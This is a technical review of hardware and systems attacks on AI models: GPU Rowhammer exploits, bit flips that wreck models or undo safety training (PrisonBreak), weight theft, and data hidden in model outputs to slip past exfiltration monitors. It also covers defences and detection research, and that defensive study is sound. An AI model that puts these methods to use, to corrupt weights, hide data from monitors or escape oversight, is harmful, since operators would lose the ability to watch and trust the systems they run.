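| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000 | ECC during the attack | IOMMU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Off | Not relevant | Five image models reduced to guessing |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Off | Off | Root access to the host |
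| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Off | Off | Read and write access to all GPU and main memory |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Off | On | Root access to the host |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,000 | On | On | Root access to the host |

### Which GPUs are vulnerable

All the successful attacks were on GDDR6 cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which came out before Ada. GPUThor found no flips on two cards in that group, the A10 and the laptop RTX 3080, or on any of the Ada cards it tested. It tested only one gigabyte of memory on each of these cards, so it may have missed weak cells. The newer cards may also have a better version of target row refresh that a different method could still evade.

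The risk to large AI services depends largely on whether the attacks work on HBM, the memory in server GPUs such as the A100 and H100. Nobody has shown a flip in the HBM of a working GPU. GPUHammer failed on the A100, and GPUThor failed on the A30, another server card. But researchers who connected HBM2 chips to special test equipment did produce flips, after about 20,000 openings. HBM3 has error correction inside the memory chip, which can hide single flips from an attacker and from anyone testing the card. According to the GPUBreach paper, NVIDIA's security notice suggests that Rowhammer may affect several generations of its GPUs, including the later Hopper and Blackwell.

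The immediate risk is to workstations and to cloud services that rent out Ampere cards with GDDR6. GPUBreach reports that two cloud companies offered such cards with ECC off by default. The attacker must be able to run code on the GPU, which rules out someone who can only send questions to a chatbot. All five attacks were laboratory demonstrations.

On some server GPUs, cloud companies can also use a feature called Multi-Instance GPU to give each customer a separate part of the memory. Lin and colleagues argued in 2025 that this would stop GPUHammer from changing another customer's data, because the attacker's rows and the victim's rows would never be in the same bank. The GPUBreach paper lists the effect on its own attack as unknown. That attack corrupts the attacker's own page tables, so it does not need the victim's data to be nearby.

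### NVIDIA's advice and possible repairs

ECC's check bits take up about 6 percent of the memory, or 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes. In the GPUHammer team's tests, ECC also slowed AI programs by between 3 and 10 percent. Before GPUThor, an operator who did not share GPUs between customers might reasonably have decided that the protection was not worth the lost memory and speed. GPUThor weakens the case for relying on ECC alone, but it also shows how much difference ECC makes, since a takeover that takes about a minute without it required four days of preparation with it.

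The GPUThor team informed NVIDIA and the main cloud companies in April 2026 and kept the work confidential until August. CyberInsider reported that NVIDIA then updated its guidance, and The Next Web dates the notice to 21 August. The researchers planned to release their code on 15 November, the first day of the conference they had written the paper for. Public code helps owners test their cards, but it also saves attackers much of the work. The code for GDDRHammer and GPUBreach was already public.

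Operators can also monitor the card's count of corrected errors, since a sudden rise may mean that someone is hammering the memory. The count is not a reliable alarm, because it largely stops after a few thousand errors and a triple flip that the card corrects wrongly looks like an ordinary correction.

NVIDIA could make takeovers harder by changing the driver. The GPUBreach paper recommends that the driver copy every message from the GPU into a separate buffer and check it before use, which would close the attack's route into the kernel. It also recommends keeping page tables in a separate region of GPU memory, or placing them at random locations, so that attackers could not put their own data beside them. These changes would not stop bits from flipping, so an attacker could still ruin a model's weights, as GPUHammer did.

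A full repair would require different hardware. Under one proposal, the memory would count how often programs open each row and refresh the neighbours when the count gets too high. Decoys would not work against this defence, because it would keep a count for every row instead of a short list. Another option is refresh management, which gives the memory chip extra time for protective refreshes when a bank is very busy. It is already part of the GDDR6 standard, but it only helps if the memory controller uses it. Hu and colleagues cite research showing that processors with DDR5 main memory do not use their version. Refresh management can also leak information, and Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it as a side channel on GPUs in *Not so Refreshing*.

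Designers could also use a stronger error-correcting code that repairs several flips in a block, though this would use more memory and reduce speed. Or they could protect page tables with a cryptographic check value, which an attacker could not match by flipping bits blindly. This would stop the takeovers even if the memory remained vulnerable, but the check would also have to cover the weights to protect the model itself.

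## How a few flipped bits change what a model does

GPUHammer ruined image models with single flips, but the attacker could not choose which weight to hit. An attacker who can choose the bits can do much more with a few flips, such as making a chatbot give wrong answers or undoing its safety training. Researchers call this a bit-flip attack. Most studies simulate the flips by changing the weights in software, so they show what the flips would do, but not that an attacker could produce them in real memory.

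### What one bit is worth

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, which works like scientific notation in base 2. In the FP16 format, one bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent and ten hold the fraction. The value is 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 15), with the sign in front. For 0.5, the exponent field is 01110, or 14, and the fraction is zero, so the value is 2^−1. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the field to 11110, or 30, and the value to 2^15, or 32,768, which is 65,536 times the original weight. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) uses the same example to show how little the other bits can matter. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the last fraction bit gives about 0.5005.

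Newer models often use BF16, which has eight exponent bits. The same flip in BF16 turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38, close to the largest number the format can hold. Later calculations may then overflow and crash the program.

To save memory, developers also convert weights to signed 8-bit integers (INT8) and store a scale factor with them. The top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64 down to 1. The number 3 is 00000011. Flipping the top bit gives 10000011, which is −128 + 3, or −125. With a scale factor of 0.01, the weight changes from 0.03 to −1.25. A single flip changes the integer by at most 128, so 8-bit weights tend to withstand flips better than 16-bit ones.

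One wrong weight can affect a whole network because each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. Suppose a sum has 4,096 products, with inputs of about 1 and weights of about 0.02, half of them negative. The products mostly cancel out, and the sum is typically about 1.3. If a flipped bit changes one weight from 0.02 to 1,311, that weight's product alone is about a thousand times the normal sum. The next layer uses the result in all its sums, so the error soon spreads to every value. Many models also rescale the values between layers, and the huge value causes this step to shrink the correct ones to almost nothing. A language model then uses the wrong token it produced as input for the next one.

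Most flips have no noticeable effect. A flip in the fraction changes an FP16 weight by at most half its value, which hardly matters in a sum of thousands of products. Many weights also multiply inputs that are usually close to zero. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier test in which 500 sign flips left a model with 1.8 billion parameters at 94 percent accuracy in judging whether film reviews were positive.

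Random flips occasionally cause a collapse. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested this on OPT-125M, a small language model, by flipping three in every 10,000 of its weight bits, or roughly 200,000 per trial. Perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text, stayed near normal in most of the 500 trials but rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst. The researchers also found single bits that could cause such a collapse when flipped alone.

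### Finding the bits that matter

A model with 8 billion parameters and 16 bits per weight has 128 billion bits, too many to test one at a time. Rakin, He and Fan published the usual shortcut in 2019, for image-recognition networks. It relies on the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's answers are on some sample questions. Training computes a gradient for each weight, which shows how fast the loss changes as the weight changes, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can use the same gradients to increase it. For small changes,

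change in loss ≈ gradient × change in weight.

A flip therefore ranks highly if the loss is sensitive to the weight and the flip changes the weight a lot. This ranking is only a rough guide, because a flip can change a weight by a very large amount. So the attacker tries the best candidates on a private copy of the model, keeps the most damaging one and repeats the search on the damaged copy.

Attackers need to choose the flips over more than one round because each flip changes the effect of the next. In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) ruined a Llama model's accuracy with 20 flips chosen in two rounds of ten. The attack failed when they chose 20 or even 50 flips in a single round.

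### From general damage to chosen answers

An attacker can use the same search for different aims by changing what the loss measures. SBFA aims to cause general damage with one flip, and considers only flips that keep the weight within its layer's normal range. This avoids crashes and hides the change from a check for extreme values. Guo and colleagues simulated the attack on seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In BF16, every model had at least eight bits that could each ruin it. One flip cut the accuracy of Qwen3-14B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 77 percent to zero. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. When only the 8-bit weights could be attacked, a single flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases. These are the best results of three runs, and the researchers assumed that an attacker could flip any chosen bit.

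The SilentStriker attack lowers the probability of the important words in correct answers while keeping perplexity low, so that the model still writes fluently. Xu and colleagues tested it on five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, simulating 50 bit flips in the 8-bit versions and 100 in the 4-bit versions. The 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B went from solving 66 percent of school maths problems to solving 8 percent, while its score for natural-sounding language fell only from 66 to 63 out of 100.

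That score overstates the attack's success, because another language model gave it under instructions to be lenient and to ignore whether the text made sense. The damaged model made a believable mistake when it named Mauna Kea in Hawaii as the tallest mountain, but it gave the boiling point of water as "something like 0.7C or 1.2C". Its perplexity also tripled, so an operator who regularly measured perplexity on a fixed text would notice the damage.

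Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, went further by choosing which wrong answers the models gave. With 3 to 14 flips, they made three models name the wrong person as the first president of the United States and give Chimborazo as the highest mountain. Plausible wrong answers were much easier to produce than arbitrary ones. One model needed 4 flips to name William Henry Harrison and Chimborazo, but 32 to name the invented "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon".

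The TFL researchers also describe flipping bits with Rowhammer in old DDR3 memory and a DDR4 module, but they give no separate success rate for real memory. Their DDR3 machine had 8 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold even their smallest models in full, which need about twice that at 16 bits per weight.

*PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) looked for bit flips that make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. In simulations on ten open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, 5 to 25 flips were enough. The models then gave harmful answers to 80 to 98 percent of 159 test requests, while their accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by an average of only 2.3 percentage points. Larger models were no harder to attack, but models with more extensive safety training needed a few more flips.

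PrisonBreak is also the best evidence that such an attack works in real memory. Using GPUHammer's method on an RTX A6000 with ECC off, Coalson and colleagues got five models to give harmful answers to 69 to 91 percent of the requests. They found ten weak memory cells but needed only two to change 19 to 25 weights per model. The GPU moved the idle model out to main memory and later back, so they could place a different weight on the same weak cell each time. The attack requires a GPU that customers take turns using, with this memory swapping switched on.

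The table compares how the four attacks affect other tasks on the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B. Xu and colleagues measured the first three rows and Guo and colleagues the last two, so small differences between the two sets may not mean much.

| Attack | Flips | School maths problems solved | Trivia questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 66% | 75% |
| PrisonBreak | 50 | 60% | 67% |
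| SilentStriker | 50 | 8% | 13% |
| TFL | 13 | 65% | 36% |
| SBFA | 1 | 0% | 0% |

TFL left the model's maths intact but roughly halved its score on trivia. Its changes are therefore less precise than the two chosen answers suggest, and a test of general knowledge would probably reveal them.

### What the attacker must know

All four attacks start from a full copy of the victim's weights, which is easy to get if the victim runs an openly published model. If the victim has trained such a model further, the attacker can search the public version for bits to flip and hope that the same ones work in the private version. Coalson and colleagues tested this in simulation. Bits chosen on one version of the Tulu 3 model worked on 70 percent of requests after a further round of safety training, compared with 87 percent for bits chosen on the final model. Bits transferred between Qwen2 models of different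 sizes worked on 16 percent.

Vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, often contain an existing language model. According to *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026), flipping single bits chosen using the language model also cuts the vision-language model's accuracy by at least half. *Invisible Hands* (2025) proposes an attack that requires no knowledge of the weights, gradients or data.

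An attacker who knows which bit to flip must also get it onto a weak memory cell that flips in the right direction. SBFA and SilentStriker do not address this problem. PrisonBreak dealt with it on the A6000 by searching only among flips that the weak cells could produce.

### The claim of a remote single-bit attack

In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that an attacker with an ordinary network connection can flip one chosen bit of a running model in about 32 seconds, with 100 percent success, and make the model malicious. They tested the attack on a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. SBFA makes it credible that flipping one bit can ruin a model, but the evidence for the remote attack is weak.

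The attacker needs a login on the victim's machine and runs a program there, so "remote" only describes how the attacker connects. The speed Yan and colleagues report, 464 accesses per second, is also far too low for Rowhammer. Main memory typically refreshes each row every 64 milliseconds, which leaves time for about 30 accesses at that speed, while flipping a bit in later DDR4 takes about 10,000. The true rate would be higher if each counted access was a long burst, but Yan and colleagues define the rate as accesses per unit of time.

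They also list 35,460 "flips" in one round against a single bit. A flipped bit stays flipped until something rewrites it, so this number probably counts attempts. They do not name the memory module or report reading the bit back to confirm it had changed.

Yan and colleagues say the attacker does not need administrator rights, but their two exact methods for finding the weight's physical address normally require them on Linux. An attacker with those rights could simply overwrite the weight.

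The evidence for the effect of a single bit is also unclear, because the description of the main tests mentions "500-bit flip units". In the most striking result, the damaged model was told "Please explain why humanity ought to be exterminated" and answered that humans should be exterminated. The researchers present this as a response to an ordinary question, but going along with a loaded request is much less surprising than turning hostile unprompted.

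### Rearranging the weights in advance

A supplier could make a model easier to damage before the victim downloads it. The order of channels inside a network is arbitrary, so a supplier can rearrange the weights without changing the model's answers, as long as connected layers use the same new order. *RegionAlign* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) uses this to gather sensitive weights in one small region of memory. The attack is meant for someone with physical access who can disturb only a small area, for example with an electromagnetic pulse.

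They simulated flips in nine models with 8-bit weights, using regions of 4,096 weights. In the attacker's best case for each model and task, flips did more damage to the rearranged version than to the original. One flip in the rearranged StableLM2-1.6B raised its perplexity from 11.5 to 68.3, while the most damaging flip they found in the same region of the original had almost no effect. But rearrangement made flips more damaging in at most six of the twelve regions they tried for each model and task, and sometimes in none.

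The physical part of the attack did not work. Wang and colleagues aimed 2,500 electromagnetic pulses at an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots. Twelve pulses changed between 8 and 112 stored weights each, but none hit the intended region. Accuracy tests would not reveal the rearrangement, because the undamaged model performs normally. If the supplier only redistributes someone else's model, a customer can compare the file's hash with the original publisher's, but this does not help if the publisher is the attacker.

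### Detecting and repairing flipped bits

The obvious defence is to hash the weights in memory at regular intervals. Xu and colleagues consider that this takes too much computation for billions of parameters. Their objection is weaker for occasional checks, since most models already read all their weights for every token.

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks the model's results instead. The operator stores the exact numbers that the undamaged model's last layer produces for a fixed input of about 200 tokens. After each answer, the software runs this input again and compares the new numbers with the stored ones before the user receives the reply. Because errors spread, even a small change in an early layer usually alters the final numbers. The method detected more than 94 percent of single bit flips and nearly all multiple flips, and slowed the models by about 1 to 7.7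 percent.

LM-Fix can also repair the damage. It compares each layer's output with a stored copy to find the damaged layer, then narrows the search to rows and columns of weights. It then solves a set of linear equations to recover the original values of up to 50 weights per layer. The extra data takes up 1.9 to 5 percent as much memory as the model, and the repair is more than 100 times faster than reloading the model.

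An attacker who knows the test input could look for bit flips that the test would miss. For example, a language model looks up each token in a table that often has more than 100,000 rows, and a 200-token test uses at most 200 of them. Unless the model also uses this table to produce its output, a flip in any other row would go unnoticed. Changing the test input regularly would make it harder for the attacker to find such flips.

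Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that operators could check less often because Rowhammer is slow, but the much faster GPUThor has since weakened this argument.

Weight clipping is a simpler defence that resets any weight outside its layer's original range. In simulations by Coalson and colleagues, it cut PrisonBreak's average success rate from 87 to 10 percent, about the rate for undamaged models. When they restricted the attack to flips within the range, the rate rose to 70 percent. Clipping would not affect SBFA's flips, which stay within the range by design. Instructing the model to first consider the user's intention cut the success rate from 89 to 8 percent, but an attacker who accounted for the instruction restored it to 89 percent.

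Wang and colleagues list several other defences but did not test them against RegionAlign. BitFlipScope finds the damaged part of a language model so that the operator can repair it. Aegis and NeuroPots were originally designed for image classifiers. Aegis adds exits to the network so that it can produce an answer without using every layer, and the attacker cannot predict which layers it will use. The exits need their own training, which takes a lot of computation for a large model.

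NeuroPots plants decoy neurons that look like good targets and checks their weights for changes. Checking a few weights takes little compute, but an attacker who recognises the decoys can aim elsewhere, and large models have many other vulnerable bits. When Guo and colleagues excluded the most vulnerable component of Llama 3.1 8B from their search, they still found 18 bits that could each ruin the model if flipped.

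These defences assume that the attacker can only flip bits. An intruder who controls the kernel can skip the check, replace the stored reference values or restore the correct weights while the test runs. An attacker with less control might damage a numerical library, as in GPUBreach. LM-Fix would probably detect this, unlike a hash of the weights, but it would miss a library that miscalculates only when a rare pattern appears in the input.

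## Copying models and user data from servers

Unlike a bit-flip attack, copying a model or its users' conversations only requires read access.

Researchers use the term "model theft" for attacks whose results differ greatly in value. Some attacks reveal only the architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the layers. This may help an attacker prepare inputs that mislead the model, but the attacker cannot run the model without its weights. Other attacks produce an approximate copy, which answers much like the original but makes more mistakes. An attacker who obtains both the architecture and the exact weights can run or retrain the model anywhere.

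### Reading memory with control of the host

Someone who controls the kernel or hypervisor can usually copy the exact weights without exploiting another flaw, and the application's own protections do not prevent this, as Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) explain in *When Agents Handle Secrets*.

The weights are also exposed in GPU memory, which TunnelS copied with modified drivers and Lin and colleagues copied with GPUBreach. A thief can normally make sense of such a copy because the weights are laid out in a regular way. Jain and colleagues propose a defence, CloakLM, that shuffles the weights and scatters them across GPU memory, so that a thief gets them in the wrong order. CloakLM does not protect against an attacker who controls the serving machine's operating system, because that attacker can also read the record of the new layout.

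Jain and colleagues also warn about attackers who control a neighbouring machine. In large clusters, GPUs belonging to different customers may share fast connections such as NVLink, and one GPU could read another's memory over them. Some servers can also read each other's memory across the network, which is dangerous if the operator has not separated customers properly.

Stealing prompts from memory can require even less access. Ibrahim and colleagues, who found 13 or 14 readable copies of each prompt, assumed the attacker had no administrator rights and could only run a program under the same user account as the model. On a personal computer, that program could be a browser extension or an editor plug-in. In a data centre, customers normally have separate accounts or virtual machines, so an attacker would usually need control of the host.

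A debugger showed where the copies came from. When a piece of text outgrows its block of memory, the program copies it to a larger block and leaves the original behind. Unpacking the request and filling in the template create more copies. Finding every copy is a bigger obstacle to cleaning up than speed, since erasing the key-value cache after each request changed the average response time by less than 0.6 percent.

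### Data left behind for another user

Ibrahim and colleagues also found a flaw in llama.cpp that exposed conversations to other customers of the same service. The program can save and reload the state of a conversation, but it did not check who owned the saved state. A customer with a valid login could therefore load someone else's conversation, and the attack worked in all 200 trials. GPU hardware and drivers have had a similar problem.

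*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) described how some GPUs failed to clear their local memory between programs. Local memory is a small, fast working area inside each of the GPU's compute units, totalling about 5 megabytes across an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. An attacker who could run an ordinary program on the same GPU could read whatever the previous program had left there.

A language model runs many small GPU programs to answer one question, so the leaks added up to about 181 megabytes per question for a model with 7 billion parameters. The leaked data included the last layer's input, which is small enough to fit in local memory. The last layer multiplies this input by its weights to produce the scores for the next token, so the attacker could repeat the multiplication and read the chatbot's answer with high accuracy.

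The weights of the last layer were too large to steal through LeftoverLocals, so the attacker had to identify the model from the leaked data and download a public copy. The attack therefore exposed conversations with openly published models but did not steal the models.

The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. NVIDIA, whose GPUs most AI data centres use, said its devices were not affected. By early 2024 Apple had fixed its newest processors, Qualcomm had issued a patch for some devices, and Imagination had released a fix to its customers. AMD did not begin releasing updates until May 2024 and was still revising the list of them in July 2025, according to its security notice *GPU Memory Leaks*. The updates add a mode that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears data between them. The mode is off by default and can reduce performance, so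 an AMD server with current drivers may still be vulnerable if nobody has switched it on.

### Recording the bus

An attacker with physical access can record the traffic between the processor and the GPU. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) is the clearest demonstration that this can yield an exact copy of a model. Their imagined attacker is a company that licenses a model, receives it inside a locked-down machine and wants to stop paying the annual fee. Secure Boot and disk encryption would not prevent the copying, because the weights still cross the PCIe bus unencrypted.

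The researchers first recorded bus traffic from models they already knew and worked out which GPU commands belonged to which type of layer. They then connected a commercial bus analyser to the victim machine and recorded the traffic while the machine classified a single image. Only 1 to 2 percent of the recorded packets were useful, and many arrived out of order. After sorting them, the researchers rebuilt each model in 5 to 17 minutes. They did this for three small image-recognition models on three consumer GPUs, and every copy had exactly the same accuracy as the original.

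Their analyser could store 4 gigabytes of traffic in each direction. The traffic for a model of about 500 megabytes slightly exceeded this, because the bus and GPU add a lot of other data. The researchers mention an analyser with 64 gigabytes, but that is far too small for the largest language models. These models also run across several GPUs, so an attacker would have to record several connections. The analyser would need to be in place when the service starts, because the weights are sent to the GPUs then and stay in their memory.

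### Side channels between customers

An attacker needs less access to use a side channel than to record a bus, but learns much less. The newest result, *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026), describes an attacker who rents one GPU in a server while the victim uses another. The two GPUs don't share GPU memory, but both reach the server's main memory through the same memory controller.

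The attacker repeatedly reads a block of its own main memory and times the reads. The reads take longer when the victim's GPU writes to many different parts of main memory. With the victim writing at a constant 4 gigabytes per second, spreading the writes over a large area instead of a small one added about 80 nanoseconds to the attacker's read time.

The cause appears to be the IOMMU, which looks up in main memory where each device may write. The more places the victim's GPU writes to, the more lookups compete with the attacker's reads. When the researchers switched the IOMMU off, the signal disappeared. Switching it off would be a poor defence, since the IOMMU also keeps rogue devices and some Rowhammer attacks out of main memory.

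The attacker could use the length of the slowdown to rank a language model's answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. Refusals are often shorter than answers, so the attacker could also tell whether the model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy (which gives refusals and answers equal weight) of up to 95.5 percent. The researchers tested five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and did not recover any text or weights.

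The attack works only if the model continuously sends data to main memory, for example because it does not fit on the GPU. It failed on about a third of newly started victim programs, because the attacker could not tell where one answer ended and the next began. A more realistic serving system, which sent its data in bursts, did not leak measurably. Operators can prevent the attack by placing customers on separate memory controllers.

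Another timing attack works over the internet. Servers often save the work they have done on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way, so the second reply starts sooner. Ibrahim and colleagues could always tell saved beginnings from new ones on four models, even over a connection with an average round trip of 78 milliseconds. An attacker would have to guess what another customer had written, and could then use the timing to check the guess.

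A GPU's power and heat readings can reveal a model's architecture. *Energon* (2025) used readings available to ordinary users and identified the model's family more than 89 percent of the time on average. It also identified details such as the number of layers and attention heads in every case. It then used this information to prepare misleading inputs, which worked on the victim's model more than 93 percent of the time. The tests used publicly available models, so the results may not hold for a secret design.

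The evidence for recovering exact weights from a large GPU's emissions is much weaker. In a proof of concept, *Kraken* (2026) measured radio emissions from an NVIDIA RTX 4090 running a language model and found that they depended partly on the weights, even in the far field, beyond the chip's immediate surroundings. *Kraken* notes that an attacker may need only a small part of the weights if the victim has customised a public model with a LoRA adapter. Even so, such attacks are slow. *BarraCUDA* (2023) recovered exact weights from small NVIDIA boards at a rate of one every five or six minutes. At that rate, recovering a billion weights would take more than 9,000 years.

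Dividing a GPU between customers does not remove every side channel. The 2024 survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* describes earlier attacks through shared caches and the NVLink connections between GPUs. It also reports that NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature left one cache of address translations shared between customers.

### The volume problem

An attacker who has read a model's weights still has to get them out of the data centre. A model with one trillion weights of 8 bits each takes up 1 terabyte. Sending it takes about 17 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

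| Stolen data | Size | Time at 1 gigabyte per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | Less than a microsecond | Less than a millisecond |
| Prompt of about 4,000 characters | 4 kilobytes | 4 microseconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Small language model | 16 gigabytes | 16 seconds | 36 hours |
| One trillion 8-bit weights | 1 terabyte | 17 minutes | 93 days |
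| The same weights compressed to 1.15 bits each | 144 gigabytes | 2.4 minutes | 13 days |

A limit on outgoing traffic can therefore give the operator weeks to notice the theft of a large model, but it does almost nothing to protect prompts and keys, which are much smaller. Song and colleagues showed that their timing channel could carry messages between two cooperating programs on separate GPUs at 20 bits per second. At that rate, a 256-bit key takes 13 seconds to send, while a terabyte would take more than 12,000 years.

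The limit on outgoing data has to cover the whole data centre. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and sends a different part of the model from each. If every server could send 1 megabit per second, a terabyte would leave in about 13 minutes. The operator also needs to enforce the limit in separate network equipment, since an intruder who controls a server can switch off a limit set in that server's software.

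The limit also cannot be lower than what customers need. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a service with 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text. That adds up to 3 terabytes a day, three times the size of the model in the table. An operator can block traffic that does not look like answers, but an attacker may then hide the stolen data inside answers, a technique called steganography. For example, a compromised server could choose between equally suitable words to encode the stolen data. The attacker would collect the answers through fake customer accounts.

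Brown and colleagues estimate how long this would take:

days = (model size × compression) / (output per account per day × accounts × hidden share).

The estimates assume a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, 200,000 fake accounts and one hidden bit in every ten sent to them. If the accounts receive only text, the theft takes 6,000 days, or 188 days if the weights are first compressed to a thirty-second of their size. If each account also receives one image a day, the theft takes 118 days without compression and 4 days with it.

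The formula also shows that the defender benefits when the theft takes longer. If the operator has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the theft each day, the attacker's chance of finishing is 0.999 raised to the number of days. For the text-only service, compression shortens the theft enough to raise that chance from about 0.2 to 83 percent. The 0.1 percent is an assumption, and it does not increase when the attacker sends more data.

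A thief can compress a model's weights before copying them off a server, which leaves less data to transfer but yields only an approximate copy. Ordinary compression has to produce a model that runs quickly, but a thief can accept a slow repair afterwards. Brown and colleagues replaced groups of weights with the nearest entries from a short list, then retrained the compressed model. A Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, stored at 1.15 bits per weight, scored 54.9 percent on the MMLU exam, compared with 56.5 percent for the original.

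Compressing a model to one thirty-second of its size, as in their estimate, leaves about half a bit per weight. At 0.58 bits, the same model scored only 48.4 percent. A larger model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5 to 61.2 percent at 2.26 bits, although the researchers gave it much less retraining. They suspect that very large models are easier to compress, and suggest that Llama 3 70B might shrink 160 times. They based that figure on how far the compressed weights differ from the originals, and did not test whether the compressed model still worked.

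### Checking answers for hidden data

Operators can slow the theft of data hidden in a model's answers by checking those answers. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second, trusted server can repeat the calculation with the same seed and check whether it gets the same tokens. The tokens sometimes differ even without an attack, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so an attacker can still hide data among these differences.

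Rinberg and colleagues found that such checks could reduce the hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of what an attacker could otherwise send, with few false alarms. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about a day. If the thief first compressed the weights sevenfold, as in the last row of the table, the theft would take about a month.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) combined evidence from many answers to catch a more patient attacker. If the attacker did not know the seed, their method typically raised the alarm after 6 to 14 answers, and it raised no false alarms in the tests. An attacker who knew the seed could hide much better. On one Qwen3 model, the method never detected an attacker who sent 0.03 bits per token over 250 answers. At that rate, sending a 256-bit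 key takes about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 answers of the length tested, while sending a terabyte takes about 260 trillion tokens. The researchers therefore concluded that monitoring can slow the theft of weights but cannot prevent the theft of small secrets.

Brown and colleagues also tried changing the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. A hidden watermark that records when and where a copy was in use was more promising. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived light retraining, but they did not test it against deliberate removal. A watermark can help the owner recognise a stolen model and trace it to the server it came from, though it cannot prevent the theft.

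### Which attackers a company can stop

The research organisation RAND published the most widely used scale for this problem in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to the security company Irregular, whose chief executive was one of the authors, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. It then defines five security levels. Rinberg and colleagues summarise them as follows:

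| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hackers in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state-level hackers in most of their top-priority operations |

Rinberg and colleagues intend their checks mainly to help a company move from SL3 to SL4.

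AI companies do not usually publish their security level. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most leading companies were completing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3 in 2026. If these outside estimates are right, a determined state could probably still steal the weights of a leading model.

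Less information is available about specific protections. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter safeguards called ASL-3 and said that it limits how much data can leave the systems holding its model weights. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force is working with more than 50 participants, including AI companies and chip suppliers, on a standard for Security Level 5, the highest level. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme to reach that level.

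None of these researchers or organisations reports a confirmed theft of a model's weights through a server's operating system, memory or bus. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two incidents of other kinds. In 2023 a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor. Neither account mentions stolen weights. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded, because a thief can copy weights without disturbing the service.

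## False camera and sensor data on phones and embedded devices

Someone who controls a phone can make an AI model reach a false conclusion by replacing the picture it receives, without changing or copying the model. Criminals already do this to pass identity checks with other people's faces.

### From the sensor to the model

A camera's sensor chip measures light and sends the readings over a short link to the phone's main chip, where an image signal processor turns them into a colour picture. The camera driver, which runs in the kernel, sets where in main memory the hardware puts each finished frame. A system service then passes the frames to the app using the camera, and the app shrinks them to the size its model requires.

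An attacker can replace the picture at any of these steps. On a modified phone, other software can intercept the app's request for a frame and return one from a stored video. A false driver can appear as an ordinary camera, so every app receives the false video. With the right equipment, an attacker can also feed false signals into the link between the sensor and the main chip, which even an unmodified operating system will pass on. The app usually can't detect the replacement because it receives only pixel values, with no signature or other proof of origin.

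In an adversarial image attack, by contrast, the attacker slightly alters a picture or an object so that the model misclassifies it, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign that people still recognise. This exploits a weakness in the model, and developers can train the model to resist it. When an attacker replaces the whole picture, the model may classify the replacement correctly. If the false video shows the account owner's face, a match is the correct result, and a more accurate model would also report one.

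### Injected video in identity checks

Banks and other companies often verify new customers' identities remotely. The customer photographs an identity document and then films their own face. One model compares the two faces, and another checks whether the video shows a live person, which is called liveness detection.

In a presentation attack, the older method, the fraudster holds a photograph, mask or screen up to the real camera. Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, notes that the best liveness detection now easily recognises screens. An injection attack sends the video directly into the software, so there is no screen to detect and little or no loss of quality.

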